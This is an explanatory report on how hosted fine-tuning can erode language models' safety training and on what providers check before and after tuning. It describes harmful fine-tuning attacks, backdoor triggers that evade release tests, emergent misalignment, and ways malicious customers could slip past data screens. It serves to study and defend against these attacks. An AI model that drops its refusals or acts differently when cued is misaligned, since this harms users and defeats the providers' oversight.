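# Rejecting Training Data or Repairing the Model: Safety Checks in Commercial Fine-Tuning Services

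## How hosted fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training

In hosted fine-tuning, an AI company trains one of its language models further on a customer's data and runs the resulting private version for that customer. The customer sends a file of examples and can then use a model with the style, format or specialist skill it wanted, but the model stays on the company's machines. The company has normally already given the model safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, such as those for working malware or help with a fraud. Fine-tuning on the customer's data can undo some of that training, even when the customer doesn't intend it and the data look harmless.

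A company that sells this service can respond by refusing bad data, limiting how far the training changes the model, repairing the model afterwards, or testing the finished model and withholding it if it fails. Which of these to rely on depends largely on how the damage arises and who causes it.

The Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. OpenAI has since begun to leave the market. It closed its self-serve platform to new customers on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining customers can't create new jobs. Models already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models, on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Microsoft still offers tuning of several OpenAI models and open ones such as Llama-3.3-70B.

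### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes how probable each possible next word is. Fine-tuning changes those numbers. In the usual supervised form, each training example consists of a system prompt $s$ (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user's message $u$, and the answer $a$ that the customer wants. If $\theta$ stands for the weights after safety training and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them, fine-tuning on $m$ examples looks for

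$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Minimizing this sum means finding the change to the weights that makes the customer's answers as probable as possible. The training program does this in small steps, each of which shifts the weights in a direction that reduces the sum for one batch of examples. The formula contains no term for refusals, so two changes that fit the customer's answers equally well score the same, even if one of them also makes the model more likely to write malware.

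Changing every weight is expensive, because each customer then needs a full copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the common shortcut, low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large matrices, and LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$ and learns only an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ and $A$ make up an adapter. A single attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. With $r = 4$, its adapter has 98,304 numbers. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the tuned model is initially identical to the original.

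Hosted fine-tuning is commercially viable because adapters are much smaller than full models. A full copy of GPT-3 took 350 gigabytes and an adapter about 35 megabytes, so storing a hundred customised models took roughly 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. One server can keep many customers' adapters in memory beside a single copy of the base model. Customers lose little performance. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and falls behind only when the data exceed the adapter's capacity.

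The provider can also subtract $BA$ at any time to recover $W_0$, so it never loses its safe model. The difficulty is keeping the customer's improvement without the damage to safety that came with it.

### From upload to serving

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes the usual process. The customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations, one per line, then creates a job by naming the file and a base model. Training takes minutes or hours. After each full pass through the data (an epoch), the service saves a checkpoint, which is a usable copy of the model at that point, and it keeps the last three. When the job finishes, the customer receives a model ID to use in requests, as with any other model, but the weights stay with the provider.

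Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes much the same process, with LoRA as the training method. After training, someone with the right permissions must deploy the model before anyone can use it, although customers can choose to have this happen automatically. Customers can also set the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples go into one step) and a multiplier on the learning rate (how big each step is).

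Since the provider handles the job at every stage, it has four points at which to act:

- Data. Screening checks the file before the job runs, and the provider rejects single examples or the whole file.
- Training run. Constrained training changes the procedure so that the customer's data cannot move the model far from its safe behaviour.
- Weights. Repair changes the weights after the customer's training in order to restore that behaviour.
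- Release. A release gate tests the finished model and decides whether the customer may use it.

Providers can combine these, and Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes evaluation of both the training data and the tuned model's outputs.

A developer that releases weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 2, loses all four. Whoever downloads the file picks the data, runs the training and keeps the result. The developer can try to harden the model beforehand and attach conditions to the licence, but it never sees the fine-tuning job. Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models close to that of open ones. That holds for a service whose checks fail, but how far it holds for others depends on how good their checks are.

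### What the first large study found

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues brought attention to the problem with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7b-Chat with Meta's own recipe. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it complies fully). The percentages below are the share of answers that scored 5.

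| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Ten examples that no moderation tool flagged | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a public instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

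Fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's moderation of training data did not stop it. Afterwards the model complied with many kinds of request that the examples did not cover. The model probably already had the ability to write malware and run scams, and the training removed what held it back, since ten examples can hardly teach those skills. Stanford HAI also interprets the result this way.

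Better moderation would have caught the job with explicitly harmful examples. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 such examples in a larger version of the experiment. But none of the tools Qi and colleagues tried, including GPT-4, flagged anything in the other set of ten examples, which did nearly as much damage. On that set, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose with longer training, from 7.3% after three epochs to 87.3% after ten.

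The finding about ordinary datasets is more awkward, because it involves no harmful intent. Alpaca holds about 50,000 machine-written instructions with answers, and Dolly holds about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks. One pass through either dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers more than fivefold. The researchers had first removed the examples that touched on safety (1,902 from Alpaca, 387 from Dolly) to imitate a customer who takes no precautions, so the datasets as published might have a smaller effect. The effect also depends on the training settings. Llama-2's rate rose to 16.1% on Alpaca at the recommended settings and to 46.4% with a higher learning rate and a smaller batch size, both of which Microsoft's customers can adjust.

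Training a small adapter can weaken a model's safety training as much as full fine-tuning does. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2's harmfulness rate was 80.6% with LoRA and 80.0% with full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was higher with LoRA (25.2%) than with full fine-tuning (16.1%), though the comparison is rough because the two runs used different learning rates and batch sizes.

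These percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are several generations old, and Qi and colleagues gave OpenAI their results before publication so that it could change its service. Researchers are still studying the effect, though. *DataShield* (2026) and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) both take it as their starting point, and the second stresses that some harmless examples do more damage than others.

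Fine-tuning on clean data does not always weaken refusals. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), reports a run in which Llama-2-7B became hardly more harmful after training only on SST2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative. They had chosen a small learning rate partly because it kept clean data from making the model much more harmful. Training on a narrow task at a small learning rate probably does little to weaken refusals, and training on a broad collection of obliging answers probably does more, but two sets of experiments on old models cannot establish that.

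Researchers have not yet established why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects later explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a sparse set of weights. If so, a little fine-tuning that alters those words or weights would be enough to weaken it.

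### Three kinds of customer

Huang and colleagues describe a customer's file by the share $p$ of its examples that are harmful. They distinguish customers who upload harmful examples on purpose from those who do so unknowingly, and treat clean data as the case $p = 0$, so a provider has three kinds of customer to consider.

A malicious customer wants the model to stop refusing harmful requests and will adapt to whatever checks the provider uses. The aim is usually to use the resulting model, but Huang and colleagues add another motive, which is to frame the provider. Because the harmful answers come from the provider's own servers, it would struggle to deny liability.

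A careless customer has a legitimate purpose but some bad examples in the training data. For example, a company might train a support assistant on years of chat logs that include abusive exchanges because nobody reviewed them first.

A customer who means no harm and has clean training data can still end up with a model that refuses harmful requests less reliably. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high-school students whose developers trust the original model's safety and never test whether fine-tuning has weakened it.

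The options affect careless, innocent and malicious customers very differently. Screening suits careless customers, because their bad examples are easy to spot and they will probably be glad to delete them. An ordinary filter finds no violation in an innocent customer's file, although some newer filters are designed to catch ordinary examples that weaken refusals. A malicious customer has every reason to send benign-looking data, in which each example, read alone, breaks no rule. Constrained training and repair act on the model regardless of who sent the file, so the provider need not guess anyone's intentions, but an innocent customer may end up with a model that does its job less well. A release gate tests only the model's behaviour, so it can reject an innocent customer's model, and a malicious customer can prepare for it.

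The choice between rejecting training data and repairing the model depends a great deal on how common unintentional harm and deliberate attacks are. Huang and colleagues state that unintentional harm is more common, which is plausible, but they give no count.

### Measuring harm, usefulness and error

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of declining, so a model that answers 33 out of 330 has a rate of 10%. Researchers also use the term when the customers fine-tuning a model mean no harm. The harmfulness rate in the 2023 study is stricter because it counts only full compliance. Rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable. For example, the GPT-3.5 Turbo model fine-tuned on Alpaca scored 31.8% on the researchers' own test but 20.2% on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions scored more crudely, by keywords.

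Utility is how well the tuned model does the customer's task and general tasks. On MT-Bench, a general test scored out of ten, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 before tuning, 7.46 after tuning on 100 harmful examples, and 6.68 after tuning on the Alpaca dataset. A provider that watched only this score would have concluded that the harmful examples did less damage than Alpaca.

Detection rate is the share of harmful jobs that a check flags, and false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that it wrongly flags. A check that flags 90 of 100 harmful jobs and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Both rates are per job, but many papers count single examples instead. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful instructions in the 2023 study, but a provider that rejects files on the first hit would still reject a file containing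 all 100. Both rates also depend on what counts as a harmful job. When an innocent customer's clean file weakens a model's refusals, a filter that passes the file is right if "harmful" describes the data, but has missed a harmful job if it describes the resulting model.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. For example, a model might refuse a request but comply when the same request includes a certain phrase. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that complied fully with 4.2% of harmful instructions without the cue and 63.3% with it. The rate for the original model was 1.8%, so a test without the cue would have revealed almost no change.

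Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the standard example, from Betley and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on code with security holes gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Secure code did not produce it, and neither did insecure code in an educational setting, so the flaws in the code cannot be the whole cause. Attack success rate can miss this damage because it counts answers to harmful requests, while these models gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

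## What providers check, forbid and leave to the customer

OpenAI and Microsoft both publish rules for rejecting a training file before a job runs and for withholding the finished model if it behaves badly. Google, Amazon and Mistral publish much less about safety checks on their customers' models. Thinking Machines, which lets customers download some of the models they tune, relies mainly on its terms of use. None of the six providers documents repairing a customer's weights.

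Companies may well run checks that their published rules don't mention, because explaining their checks in detail would help malicious customers get around them. The rules do show what each company has committed to and what it expects customers to do for themselves.

### Checks on the training data

OpenAI rejects fine-tuning files that contain "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or are intended to produce model outputs that violate them. These two grounds come from an error message that a customer posted in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

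"Too many" implies a threshold, so a file with a few violations can presumably pass, but the message gives no number. The second ground is what the model would learn from the file. In principle, this could cover data that looks benign, though OpenAI doesn't explain in the message how it judges what a file is for. The customer had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them, so passing that tool doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will accept a file.

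Microsoft checks the training data for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If its filter finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails and the customer isn't charged. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have customised the content filters on their own applications. Microsoft's sample error message lists the categories that caused the failure but not the examples, which makes them hard to find in a file of 50,000 lines. The rules, as they stood in November 2025, list GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 but not the open models that Microsoft also tunes.

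The four categories seem narrow. Malware and fraud, for example, don't obviously belong under violence, sex, hate or self-harm. But a broader filter could block useful jobs that need objectionable data. In July 2024, Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* described a model tuned to moderate comments on internet forums, including insults, threats and explicit content. Tuning raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. The training data for such a model has to include some insults and threats, so a filter that ignores a file's purpose could easily reject it.

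Anthropic offered this tuning through Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that hosts models from several developers. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that automated tests raise when a job's materials may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS tells the customer to remove anything inconsistent with Anthropic's usage policies or to contact support. The guide lists no equivalent error for Amazon's own Nova models or Meta's Llama.

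The Anthropic check may no longer apply to any new tuning jobs. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only tunable Claude model. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, customers can't start new tuning jobs on a model once it enters "legacy" status. Claude 3 Haiku entered that status on 10 March 2026, and its support ended on 10 September.

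Google Cloud's overview of Gemini tuning lists caps on file size (one gigabyte for Gemini 2.5 Flash) and on the number of examples, but mentions no check for harmful material. Mistral's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* describes a validation step before training starts, but discusses only format problems. Mistral has marked the feature as deprecated and no longer actively supports it. Its *Changelog* dates the service's launch to 5 June 2024 but has no entry for the deprecation.

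### Tests of the finished model

When a job finishes, OpenAI tests the resulting model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content involving minors, encouragement of self-harm, propaganda and instructions for illegal acts. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in any one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories caused the block.

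OpenAI's guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of test questions, so a customer can't work out in advance how much a model can get wrong and still pass. All 13 categories describe kinds of content. None covers backdoors, which the test would presumably miss unless its questions happened to include the cue that triggers them.

Before release, Microsoft tests the finished model in simulated conversations, using the same approach as in its tests of base models. It measures how often the answers contain harmful content in the four categories it also uses to check the training data. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft names the categories involved, tells the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job, and again charges nothing.

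Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace for that customer, doesn't store the training data for it, and logs only "deployable" or "not deployable". This helps confidentiality, but the log doesn't show whether a model passed comfortably or barely. If a customer's job passed at the fifth attempt, the log wouldn't show whether the customer had corrected an honest mistake or had been testing how much the check would allow.

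Google also offers an evaluation, but it is optional and the customer decides what to measure. The code sample in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* scores a tuned model for fluency. The customer pays for the evaluation, according to Google's overview. A customer could use it to test refusals, but the overview does not make deployment depend on the result.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, gives Google more credit. Its *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) states that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have safety mitigations in place for tuning. However, the supporting link for Google leads to a page on the Gemini API's safety settings, which filter a running model's inputs and outputs. This protection is useful, but it doesn't test how fine-tuning changed the model.

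AWS leaves most of the testing to customers. Its *Responsible use*, a guide to the first version of Nova, says that AWS and its customers share responsibility for safety, and recommends that customers evaluate the model's outputs for their own purpose. The guide describes no test that could block a tuned model. In February 2026, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* announced that customers could tune two open models, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with a method that rewards good answers instead of supplying examples of them. Customers can use the tuned models immediately, with no further deployment steps.

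AWS does vet customers who want to adjust content moderation in Nova Lite and Nova Pro. *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) explains that, since October 2025, organisations with an approved business need have been able to change settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, while protections for children and privacy stay fixed. This seems a sensible way to handle customers such as forum moderators, who need a model to process material that a uniform test would penalise it for handling. It depends on AWS being able to tell honest applications from dishonest ones, and the announcement doesn't explain how AWS decides.

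### Intermediate checkpoints

If a provider tests only the final model, a customer could deploy an earlier checkpoint that would have failed the same tests. Longer training did more damage in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, so earlier checkpoints would often be safer, but that isn't guaranteed and a release gate shouldn't depend on it.

OpenAI probably tests the saved checkpoints that customers can use, but neither its guide nor its *Safety checks* document confirms this. The guide describes a test of "the resulting model" once the job is complete. *Safety checks* mentions checks on "all fine-tuned models", which would include checkpoints if OpenAI counts them as models.

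Microsoft is clearer, at least about paused jobs. Muralidharan (2025), in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning*, explains that pausing a job creates a checkpoint that the customer can deploy after a safety evaluation. The customer can pause after as little as one training step, so the rule applies even very early in training. Customers can also copy checkpoints to other regions and subscriptions within their organisation. Deleting the original doesn't delete the copies, so a provider that later found a fault in a model would need to locate every copy.

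Google gives each intermediate checkpoint its own endpoint, an address where the customer can send requests, unless the customer chooses to keep only the last checkpoint. AWS lets customers of its reinforcement tuning examine intermediate checkpoints and pick the best performer. Neither company mentions safety tests for these checkpoints when describing the feature. Providers could close this gap without much trouble by testing a checkpoint when a customer first asks to deploy it, which would avoid spending money on tests of the many checkpoints nobody uses.

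### Constrained training and repair

Most providers let customers adjust the training run, and their limits don't seem intended for safety. Google, for example, allows adapter sizes of up to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It explains adapter size in terms of how complex a task the model can learn and how much data that takes. A small adapter doesn't protect a model by itself, since fine-tuning with LoRA weakened Llama 2's refusals about as much as full fine-tuning did.

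Anthropic came close to claiming constrained training when it announced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku. It wrote that its technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". Anthropic described the result there but not the method, which could equally be a limit on the training run or a change to the weights afterwards.

AWS is more specific about Nova Forge, a service for customising Nova more deeply than ordinary fine-tuning allows. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, customers can mix their own data with examples Amazon has selected. AWS says this reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new material, and helps to preserve "safety benefits". Training on the mixture favours weights that make both Amazon's and the customer's answers probable, so it penalises changes that fit the customer's examples but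 make Amazon's answers less probable.

How much protection this gives depends on the customer's choices. Mixing is optional, and customers may also start from a checkpoint that Amazon saved before it finished training the model. AWS's announcement doesn't give a figure for how much of the safety training survives.

OpenAI and Microsoft leave repair to the customer. Both block the damaged model, and the customer trains another. OpenAI suggests using the failed categories to decide what to retrain, and refers customers to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, for ideas about what data to add. Microsoft asks for a corrected file. A provider might repair weights without announcing it, but customers have reason to want to know, because repair would change the model they had tested and paid for.

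The table lists what each company states in the documents discussed here, including Thinking Machines' terms. A company marked "None stated" may still have a check.

| Provider | Data before training | Training run | Weights after training | Finished model before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rejects files with too many violations, or that aim at forbidden outputs | None stated | None stated; customer retrains | Tests 13 categories and blocks failures |
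| Microsoft (GPT models) | Rejects four kinds of harmful content above a set severity | None stated | None stated; customer resubmits | Simulates conversations and blocks failures |
| Google Cloud | Limits on size and number of examples | None stated for safety | None stated | Optional evaluation that the customer designs |
| AWS | Automated tests against Anthropic's terms, for Claude only | Optional mixing with Amazon's data in Nova Forge | None stated | None stated; customer evaluates |
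| Mistral (deprecated) | Format validation | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Thinking Machines | Right to review, without an obligation | None stated | None stated | None stated; customer may download certain weights |

### After release

Even OpenAI, which has the longest list of tests, tells customers to run their own evaluations before putting a tuned model into a product. The dashboard it offers for these evaluations is due to shut down on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, a separate testing tool, instead.

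Providers can also monitor how people use a model after deployment. OpenAI sorts requests by risk and can cut off organisations that repeatedly send dangerous ones, but it describes this system for GPT-5 and later models. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, so the system doesn't seem to cover models customised this way.

On Bedrock, customers are responsible for both the data they put in and what the model produces. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS "may use" automated detection of misuse, may ask a customer to explain suspicious activity, and may suspend access if the customer doesn't answer or breaks the rules. Such monitoring could catch a harmful model that every earlier check had missed, but only after someone had used the model to do harm or tried to.

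### OpenAI's decision to close the service

A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing in stages. It shut out new organisations in May 2026 and, on 2 July, those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. In January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs and, eight days later, retire GPT-4.1. A customer who tunes that model at the last moment will therefore have the result for little more than a week, although OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a retired model.

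OpenAI gave its reason in an email to developers. According to the software company Tessl, which quoted the email on its blog, OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. If a customer can get the right style by asking for it, there is less need to train a special model. This argument is about what customers need and gives no grounds for thinking that OpenAI acted for safety reasons.

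The argument holds for some uses of fine-tuning. OpenAI's guide recommends supervised fine-tuning for four purposes: classification, nuanced translation, output in a particular format, and correcting failures to follow instructions. Better base models deal most directly with the last two. Google still recommends tuning when a task is too complicated to define in a prompt, or when the customer wants to avoid sending a long list of examples with every request. Some OpenAI customers will miss fine-tuning. One complained in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, that the decision hurt the main appeal of using OpenAI's services.

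Whatever its motive, OpenAI's closure could make the market as a whole either safer or less safe. Customers who switch from tuning to prompting no longer change the weights, so they can't weaken the model's safety training by accident. Those who still want tuning will go elsewhere. Before April 2026, Microsoft was inviting customers to bring their data and existing OpenAI code to its own service. It planned to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, and tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for a year after it stops training them. Customers who move there will face Microsoft's two checks, but those who move to a company that tunes open models may face none.

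### Leaving responsibility with the customer

Thinking Machines Lab's service, Tinker, trains models on the company's machines, but its *Service Terms of Use*, revised on 10 January 2026, allow the company to let customers download the weights of certain open models, together with any changes the customers have made. The company's own models are excluded unless it agrees otherwise in writing.

Customers are responsible for their datasets and must make sure they use them legally. Thinking Machines accepts no liability to customers in connection with the models they create. It has "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor how customers use the service and what they upload, and it can suspend anyone who breaks its acceptable use policy. Suspension prevents further training but does not affect models the customer has already downloaded.

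A second document, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, updated on 15 July 2026, covers weights the company releases. It bans uses such as malware and scams, as well as attempts to remove a model's protective measures for such purposes. The ban doesn't cover customers whose ordinary data weaken those measures by accident. The policy also requires companies that build products on the weights to tell users about known material limitations, but a company that never tests its model may not know of any.

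The best argument for leaving so much to customers is that checks achieve little when the base weights are public. A malicious customer whom a host rejects can download the same model and train it on the same data, using their own or rented machines, without any check. Little in the weights themselves prevents this either. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the weights that DeepSeek, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI and Google had released. Meanwhile, honest customers have to let the host inspect their confidential data and risk a wrongful rejection.

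When AWS's classifiers flag traffic to OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days so that it can look for abuse. It exempts OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, including gpt-oss-20b, which customers can tune. AWS doesn't explain the exemption, but it would make sense if the company thought monitoring was less worthwhile for models that anyone can run privately.

This argument works well for a malicious customer who has the skill and equipment to train a model alone, but less well for one who doesn't. Hosts make training easier, so their checks would probably deter some people who couldn't do it themselves, at least until they found a host with no checks.

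The argument that customers could train the model elsewhere doesn't apply to careless and innocent customers, because they aren't trying to evade anything. A company that builds a customer-support assistant would want to know if its model had started answering harmful requests, as Llama 2 did after one pass through the Alpaca dataset. The host could run a standard safety test and send the results with the weights. Honest customers could then act on the results, though malicious ones would ignore them. Since the host wouldn't block any models, no customer would lose a legitimate one to a false alarm.

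The fact that a model's weights are public is also a weaker excuse when the tuned model stays on the host's servers. A customer who downloads a model from Tinker can run it without the company's help, but a gpt-oss-20b tuned on Bedrock runs on AWS's machines, so AWS can refuse to run it at any time. The customer might then run a similar model privately, but would have to find the hardware and would no longer be using AWS to cause harm.

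## The case for rejecting training data before the job runs

A provider that rejects a bad file before training never creates the harmful model, so it has no damaged weights to repair and no checkpoint that a customer might have copied. The other three options all require a training run on the customer's data, so none of them has this advantage.

Screening also takes little computation compared with training. For each training example, the provider has to run the model forwards, work backwards to find how each weight should change, and repeat both steps in every epoch. A classifier needs only one forward pass per example, usually through a smaller model. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the AI company Reflection that uses 3.2 billion of its 28.7 billion weights on each token (a word or part of a word) and runs on a single graphics processor.

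Careless customers benefit the most, because a rejection can show them what to fix. Microsoft's actual rejection messages can contain more detail than the sample in its guide. Ayala (2025) quoted one in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that included a count of 70 violent examples and a field for sample line numbers. A customer who had accidentally left abusive chat logs in a file could delete them in minutes.

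Ayala's company could not, because it was training a classifier and needed those examples. Microsoft had approved the company to change the content filters on its deployed models, but the training job still failed.

OpenAI's rejections are harder to act on. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer reports that OpenAI refused a file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models after accepting the same file for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged nothing in the file, even at a threshold of 0.001. If this account is right, OpenAI checks data for newer models differently, and the customer can't tell which lines to change. OpenAI may be vague on purpose to avoid helping malicious customers, but vague messages also make it harder for honest customers to fix their files.

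### From scores to a decision

A content screen starts with a classifier that scores each training example. The classifier Iris, for example, gives the user's request 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, and scores the answer the same way. Ovalle and colleagues built Iris to review logged conversations, but a training example has the same form.

The provider then sets a threshold. By default, Iris flags an item if any of its scores reaches 0.5. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more harmful items. Microsoft sets its threshold by severity, so it can accept mildly violent text and still reject graphic violence.

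Finally, the provider must decide what to do with a file that contains flagged examples. It can remove those examples and train on the rest, or refuse the whole job once the number or share of flags passes a limit. Microsoft and OpenAI refuse the job, at least for text. For images, OpenAI seems to remove individual examples. According to a user in the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, the service fetches each example's image, runs it through moderation and rejects the example if the image fails. A network timeout produces the same message as a real violation, so a customer could lose good examples without learning why.

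Removing flagged examples always leaves in whatever the classifier missed. Refusing the whole file keeps every harmful example out of training if the file exceeds the limit, but lets them all in if it doesn't.

### How much the classifiers miss

Huang and colleagues tested one moderation model for their 2024 survey. It passed 7.71% of harmful examples as harmless and flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. They concluded that simple filtering was not enough.

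Even in 2024, the 7.71% figure made moderation models in general look better than they were. The model, BeaverDam-7B, came from the BeaverTails project, which also produced a dataset of harmful and harmless answers. *Legilimens* (2024) reports that BeaverDam-7B missed 8.1% of harmful items in that dataset but 71.1% in another, OIG-Safety. OpenAI's moderation tool missed from 0.8% to 87.0%, depending on the dataset. A classifier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a customer's file unless the test data resemble that file.

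Newer classifiers do better, though the best results still come from their developers' own test sets. When Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items, Iris caught 93.2% of harmful answers and 78.6% of harmful requests. The next best models were Shieldstral-1.0-3B for answers (65.7%) and Qwen3.8-27B for requests (66.1%).

General-purpose models did much worse under the 5% limit than their F1 scores suggest. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost tied with Iris on requests by F1, but it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the limit. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold high enough to let most harmless items through also misses many harmful ones. A provider that screens with a prompted chatbot would have this problem as soon as customer complaints about false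 alarms led it to raise the threshold.

Iris did worst on requests about chemical weapons, where a mistake could matter most, catching 61.1% of them. It is meant only for English. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to set thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, because the false positive rate may differ from the one the researchers measured.

Two other comparisons confirm that it is hard for a classifier to catch most harmful items without flagging many harmless ones. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a processor for language models, tests several classifiers. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged only 6.8%, but its F1 on English text was 13 to 15 points below Polyglot-DC2-Guard's, which wrongly flagged 9.8%. *ExpGuard* (2026) presents a classifier for finance, health care and law that missed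 10.5% of harmful items in those fields, the lowest rate in its comparison.

### A file with 50 harmful examples

Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 examples, 50 of them harmful, and the provider removes whatever its classifier flags. The table shows the results at the rates above, rounded to whole examples.

| Classifier | Harmful examples left, of 50 | Harmless examples removed, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
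| Moderation model in the 2024 survey | 4 | 35 |
| Iris, scoring answers | 3 | up to 48 |
| Iris, scoring requests | 11 | up to 48 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B, scoring answers | 17 | up to 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, scoring requests | 17 | up to 48 |

The figures for answers are probably the better guide, because fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the answers, not the requests. A provider could flag an example if either the request or the answer scores too high. This would catch more of the 50 but also remove more of the 950.

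In 2023, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests. Filtering that leaves three or four harmful examples would get below that number, but filtering that leaves 11 or 17 would not. The comparison is rough, because those ten examples made up the whole training file, whereas here the remaining harmful examples would be mixed with about 900 harmless ones. Huang and colleagues found that a model becomes more harmful as the harmful share of its training data rises. At the survey's rates, filtering would cut that share from 5% to about 0.4%, so it would probably prevent much of the damage.

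However, the *number* of harmful examples that pass the screen grows with the file. About 193 would remain in a file of 50,000 examples with the same 5% share. The ones that pass aren't a random sample of the original 50 harmful examples, since a classifier is most likely to miss the subtle ones. The calculation also assumes that the customer hasn't tried to get around the screen.

When a file is heavily contaminated, refusing the job works better than these numbers might suggest. At the survey's rates, a clean file of 1,000 examples would produce about 36 flags and the contaminated one about 81. If the classifier's errors are independent of each other, a limit of 55 flags would almost always tell them apart. But a file with ten harmful examples among 990 harmless ones would produce only about 45 flags, so it would usually pass and all ten would go into training.

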